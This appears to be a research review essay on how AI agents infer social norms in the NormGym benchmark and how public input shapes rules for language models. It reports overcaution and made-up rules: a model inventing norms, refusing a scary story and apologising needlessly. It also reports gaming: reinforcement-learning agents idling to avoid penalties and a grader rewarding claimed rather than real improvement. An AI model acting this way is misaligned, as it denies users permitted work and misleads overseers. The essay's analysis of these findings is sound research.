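One of the access norms forbids leaving through the bottom door. The newcomer starts in a café with other agents controlled by simple planning programs. Its task is to take a seat and then leave through any door, and nothing blocks the bottom one. At each step, it moves one square or waits, and writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. One of the other agents ignores the norm, and when it leaves through the bottom door, it gets a red X that everyone can see. A newcomer that misses this and uses the same door also gets an X, and it earns 10 points for leaving but loses 20 for the violation. Another newcomer then enters with the same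 memory, and this continues for 200 steps.

The researchers then freeze the last stated belief and test it in new episodes. The newcomer's seat is now close to the bottom door, so an agent that takes the shortest way out breaks the norm. An agent with the right belief walks to another door and earns almost 20 points in total, while one that uses the bottom door ends up slightly below zero. Each norm has three tests in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library. The agent passes a test only if it finishes its task without a violation.

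| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Don't leave through the bottom door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue one step to the right of the counter, then straight back | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
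| Allocation | 11 | No more than two agents in the marked zone | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All | 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |

These scores are from the café, and in unfamiliar places the three models dropped to 51.3%, 40.7% and 16.7%. Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. The tasks weren't the main obstacle for the strongest models, since Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals. The last column shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could follow most of the norms once it knew them.

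### Learning only from one's own mistakes

The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching agents that complied. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must stay at least a certain distance from members of other groups. It then saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without sanction, but dropped the belief only when it got an X itself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, which update a probability for every candidate rule, would have dropped it much earlier.

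Claude Opus 5 instead tended to add rules to the real one, and 43% of the rules in its final beliefs had no basis in the norm. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but also invented a route to the exit and areas to avoid. If such an agent could report others, it might accuse them in good faith of breaking rules that don't exist.

Training a small model (Qwen3-VL-4B) to judge other agents' behaviour made it fairly good at spotting norm violations but did not enable it to follow the norms itself. Its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 79.9% on norms it had not trained on, but it still failed every interactive test. Training it to choose permitted actions as well raised its success rate to 13.7% (seven of 51 tests).

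Fifty people played NormGym, each under two norms drawn from a random half of its 50 norms. The best result for each norm averaged 88%, but with about four players per norm, this shows only that the tasks are solvable and is little guide to how well a typical person would do. Most players said they relied on watching others, or equally on that and on their own violations. Another 30 people assessed GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of the models' stated beliefs and agreed with about 70% of them. They saw each rating and the reasons for it before judging it, which may have swayed them. Li and colleagues did not ask anyone which norms the community should have or whether breaking them deserved a sanction.

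### What people would have to specify

If people can state a norm, telling the agent seems better than letting it guess. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than twice as often when it knew the rule. But the norms in NormGym are so exact that a program can detect every violation. Norms that people care about, such as those against deceiving customers or overfishing, need someone to interpret them. A developer who asks people for such a norm should therefore also ask them to judge borderline cases, and measure how often the automated judge agrees with them.

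People would also have to say how many mistakes they will tolerate. Suppose a rule removes 60% of violators and 10% of compliant agents. In a population of 100 where half are violators, the share of bad agents Ye and Steinhardt assumed, it removes 30 violators and five compliant agents. If only ten of the 100 are violators, it removes six violators and nine compliant agents. The same rule could be acceptable in the first population and unacceptable in the second, even though the norm and the error rates are the same.

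The size of the penalty needs the same care. Ye and Steinhardt punished every offence, from an exaggerated advertisement to hate speech, with permanent removal, and they suggest trying suspensions or reduced visibility. Harsh penalties can also keep agents from completing their tasks. Li and colleagues trained conventional reinforcement-learning agents separately on each norm. In the café, one type of agent completed every task when there were no penalties for violations and collisions, but with penalties it reached only 10.7% of its goals and spent more than half of its steps waiting. It mostly avoided penalties by doing nothing, like the agent that stands idle in the orchard.

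A platform that replaced the company policies with rules gathered from the public would still have to decide what happens to an agent that files a false report. Respondents may want to forgive a first mistake, or to treat a deliberate lie as worse than the offence it alleges. The growing penalties can't single out deliberate lies, because they depend only on whether the checker rejected a report, not on why the agent filed it.

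## Asking the public to write rules for language models

Developers can train a language model on rules written in ordinary sentences, so they can ask the public to write those rules. A rule such as "AI should be respectful" applies to every conversation the model will have, and the model has to work out what it requires in each one. People who write rules state a general principle directly, whereas researchers had to infer one from the judgments that visitors to the Moral Machine made about single dilemmas. The rule writers also have to share one set of rules, while each participant in the orchard study had a separate judge.

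### A thousand Americans and 275 statements

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the researchers trained a model on the answers using Constitutional AI, a training method based on a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's employees had put together the constitution for the company's Claude models, so the researchers could compare the public's rules with the company's.

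The 1,002 participants matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues doubt that this screening biased the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than meeting both requirements, so the sample probably leans towards people interested in AI.

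Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants had to vote on 30 before adding any, and in the end they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (That is about 38 votes each. The paper gives 34, which is the number of votes per statement.)

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a chatbot couldn't do, which left 275 statements. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything. That statement is an enforcement norm, and agents that can report one another, like those Ye and Steinhardt studied, could follow it.

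### Agreement in both groups

Huang and colleagues wanted rules that people with different outlooks could accept. They sorted participants into groups by how similarly they had voted and found two groups, one about twice as large as the other. For each statement s, they then calculated the group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated share of each group g that agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

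Suppose 86% of participants agree with each of two statements. If the first has 86% support in both groups, its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If the second has 98% support in the larger group and 64% in the smaller one, its score is 0.63. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would become a rule.

The researchers chose the cut-off to keep the two constitutions similar, in case the training worked badly with an unfamiliar kind of list. They counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off near the median score of 0.70. Each statement had received only about 139 votes on average, so a score near the cut-off has a typical chance error of about 0.05, and luck probably decided some of the borderline cases.

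*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. This understates the requirement, because no statement could pass with less than 72.3% support in either group. But the formula protects a minority only if the sorting identifies it as a group. Suppose a rule would harm 10% of people, spread evenly across the two groups. Even if all of them vote against it, the rule can still score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

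### From a statement to a reward

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 rules, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlap. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. They also tend to promote good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often discourage bad behaviour.

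People write the rules, but a language model does all the grading during training. It compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits a rule better. These choices train a preference model, which then supplies the reward.

The grader had no instructions for resolving conflicts between rules. One of the public's rules forbids advice on how to commit unlawful acts, and another favours the answer most likely to "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter". Every rule counts equally, so the answer favoured by more rules tends to win. If ten rules bear on a request and seven favour the first answer, a grader that applies one of the ten at random will pick that answer 70% of the time. The researchers merged duplicates partly to stop repeated ideas from gaining extra weight, but some repetition remained. For example, "as truthful as possible" is a separate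 rule from "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs to the model and write that these "will need much more human input and care".

Participants also didn't decide how much weight to give harmlessness relative to helpfulness. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier post about the project, reports that the first models were annoying. One answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses, which it called inappropriate and harmful. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, which probably changed the model's everyday behaviour more than many of the 75 rules did.

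### How the two models differed

The public's model and the company's model had the same training apart from the constitution. They did equally well on tests of general knowledge and maths. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. The team trained only one model on each constitution, so the reduction in bias may have come from the length or style of the public's list rather than the views in it. A third model, trained on 75 rules written by a different set of employees, would have helped show which explanation was right.

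Human raters noticed little difference between the models. The largest gap in their ratings was 22 Elo points, which means that raters chose one model over the other about 53% of the time. It is unclear which model did better, because this measure is labelled harmlessness in the paper's text and harmfulness in its table. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

The researchers also gave both models questions from American opinion surveys. The model with the public's rules gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the company's model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. This isn't necessarily a failure to follow the public's norms, because people may hold strong political opinions and still think a chatbot should keep out of politics.

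### What "least scary" requires

One of the public's rules is "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and the company's model wrote one. Nobody asked the people who supported the rule whether it should apply to fiction. They may have meant that a chatbot shouldn't frighten or threaten its users, and it seems unlikely that many of them wanted to stop people from reading ghost stories.

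Another rule favours answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered "Absolutely!" and said it grew smarter with more data. The company's model said it could not learn from new experiences. The rule was presumably about how the AI should behave, but the grader could satisfy it by preferring answers that only claimed improvement.

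Huang and colleagues take such examples as evidence that the models' behaviour reflects their constitutions, but two of the researchers had written the prompts to bring out differences, and at least one example is doubtful. The researchers asked both models about the public's rule against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. They count the answer from the public's model as agreement, but the answer also included a warning that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency, which is close to an argument against the rule.

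The researchers had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how well such models follow any specific principle. It also cites research in which a few general principles made a model fairly harmless, while specific ones were better at steering the details of its behaviour. Huang and colleagues concede that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour, letting them discuss the rules, and asking them to judge particular cases.

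### Starting from answers instead

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged particular cases. About a third of them were in the United States, and all of them could read English. OpenAI wanted to know whether they agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, but didn't ask them to read it.

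Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion, each with four possible answers. They ranked the answers, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. The language model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and on average participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.

The 80% figure probably refers to pairs of answers, in which case a random ranking would score 50%. A participant who ranks four answers A, B, C, D agrees with a ranking of B, A, C, D on five of the six pairs, or 83%. Judging whether 80% is high also requires knowing how often participants agreed with one another.

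Some of the agreement may also come from something other than the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the document. The company could check this by having the model rank the answers without the Model Spec, or with some of its rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80%, the survey would be weak evidence about whether people support the rules.

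Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept the wording that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher's method is hard to use with many more participants.

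### Who has the last word

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rules on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica.

OpenAI was cautious about turning the rankings directly into rules because participants judged one conversation at a time. A person who sees one political message written for one voter may find it harmless, but a rule that permits it could also let someone send tailored messages to millions of voters. Participants who judged erotica likewise did not have to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. These are decent reasons, but OpenAI could have explained them to the participants and asked again.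 It acknowledges that it never showed participants the final proposals.

The survey was advisory. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec, especially platform-level rules. It also worries that a largely automated process may lack legitimacy, because people can't easily see how their answers led to a new rule.

Public input has had some effect on a rule document in use. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had already informed some changes. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in methods such as collective alignment. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer exercise that pairs contested prompts with explicit, crowdsourced criteria. Scores based on these criteria can predict how people rank answers outside the original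 sample. They also show why people prefer one answer to another, so someone who disagrees with a ranking can argue with the reason for it.

### Rules that hardly anyone opposes

Selecting rules by agreement favours rules that nobody would argue about. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". People on opposite sides of almost any moral question can vote for these, because each expects the model to share their idea of what is good.

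The method selected strongly against potentially controversial statements. The organisers labelled eight of their own 21 statements this way, including ones about free speech, historical injustice and the needs of marginalised communities. Only one of the eight, on conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart among the final 75 rules, compared with about ten of the other 13. The organisers also wrote one statement that put the common good before individual preferences and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither is in the constitution, so the model got no guidance on how to choose between the two.

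Huang and colleagues argue that the high agreement is a strength because it reveals common ground between people with diverse backgrounds, and because groups are less likely to reject rules they helped to choose. This is a fair argument for a chatbot's default manners, but it is weaker for hard cases. The model still has to respond when a user asks about abortion or gun control, and its response will follow from its other training rather than from a rule that people chose. For the same reason, a platform that gathered enforcement norms this way would probably get a rule like "punish fairly" but no rule about who may punish whom.

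*What are human values* (2024) reports a trial in which 500 Americans considered three deliberately divisive prompts, including one about advice on abortion, and voted on which values were wisest. Almost 90% felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the result was fair even if their own value didn't win. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, were often ranked among the wisest. People may therefore accept a process that favours some values over others, at least in a small trial where the result doesn't yet govern a chatbot they use.

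### Agents that speak for people

Discussing hard questions takes far more time than clicking "agree". In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could discuss such questions on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about an AI policy question and then represents that person in a written discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate agent drafts and revises the group's policy.

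The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, first used simulated people with life stories written by a language model. The drafts from 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents included penalties for agents that cause harm and protection for agents that report others, modelled on the rules for human whistleblowers. People might be asked to judge enforcement norms like these, but no real person had proposed or approved them.

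All of these discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The simulated people readily accepted policies written in ordinary language, as the voters on Polis had accepted rules such as "most acceptable". To force a disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets, asking each group to divide 100% of its funding among four priorities. In the privacy budget, for example, more money for limits on government surveillance means less for the other three priorities.

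### Talking more and conceding less

In a further 5,947 discussions, the researchers varied the agents' instructions at random and measured how close the group's budget came to what each simulated person had wanted. If p is the person's budget and q the group's, with each priority's share in percentage points, the similarity is

$$100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |p_k - q_k|$$

Someone who wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 but gets an even split of 25 each is off by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. These differences add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the similarity is 100 minus 20, or 80.

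Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them plainly. Speaking later in the round also helped, and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the four other models. Telling agents to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

These results raise a fairness problem, because two people with the same views could have unequal influence if one knew how to instruct an agent or could afford a better model. If everyone told their agents to be stubborn and write long messages, the advantage might cancel out, but the discussions would get worse. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often an agent may speak but have not tested this. Fixing the length of messages and giving everyone the same model would remove two of the advantages.

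### What 746 people thought of it

The researchers then recruited a sample of real people that reflected the American population by age, gender, race and politics. Each of the 746 participants in the final analysis tried three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one, the participant joined the discussion directly. In another, an agent represented the participant. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. The other four members of every group were simulated, so no participant had a discussion with another human.

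On a ten-point scale, participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion for satisfaction, and 82% for fairness. The 68% comes from one of three measures of satisfaction, and the same calculation gives lower figures for the other two. The scores in the table are in standard deviations.

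| Measure | Agent, compared with single AI | Direct discussion, compared with single AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | About 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | About 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Participants mostly thought their agents had represented them accurately. Some complained that their agent gave in too easily, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." People with less cooperative agents were happier with being represented, which suggests that many users would choose the setting that gives an agent extra influence. Participants split evenly when comparing representation by an agent with a discussion among humans, but they had to imagine the discussion.

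Participants also changed their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had represented them. Part of this may be the ordinary inconsistency that Boerstler and colleagues found when they repeated questions about kidney patients. If the rest is a real change of mind, an agent that relies only on the interview is arguing for a budget that the participant would no longer choose. The agent could show the participant the strongest objections before the group settles on a policy, but this would take up some of the time it was supposed to save.

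Satisfaction doesn't show whether the agents reached the policy people would have reached themselves. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their simple budget task makes changes in the group's decisions hard to detect. A direct test would have five people discuss a budget, have their five agents discuss it separately, and compare the results. Researchers would need to repeat this with many groups, and have some groups of people discuss the budget twice, because even the same five people might not reach the same decision both times.
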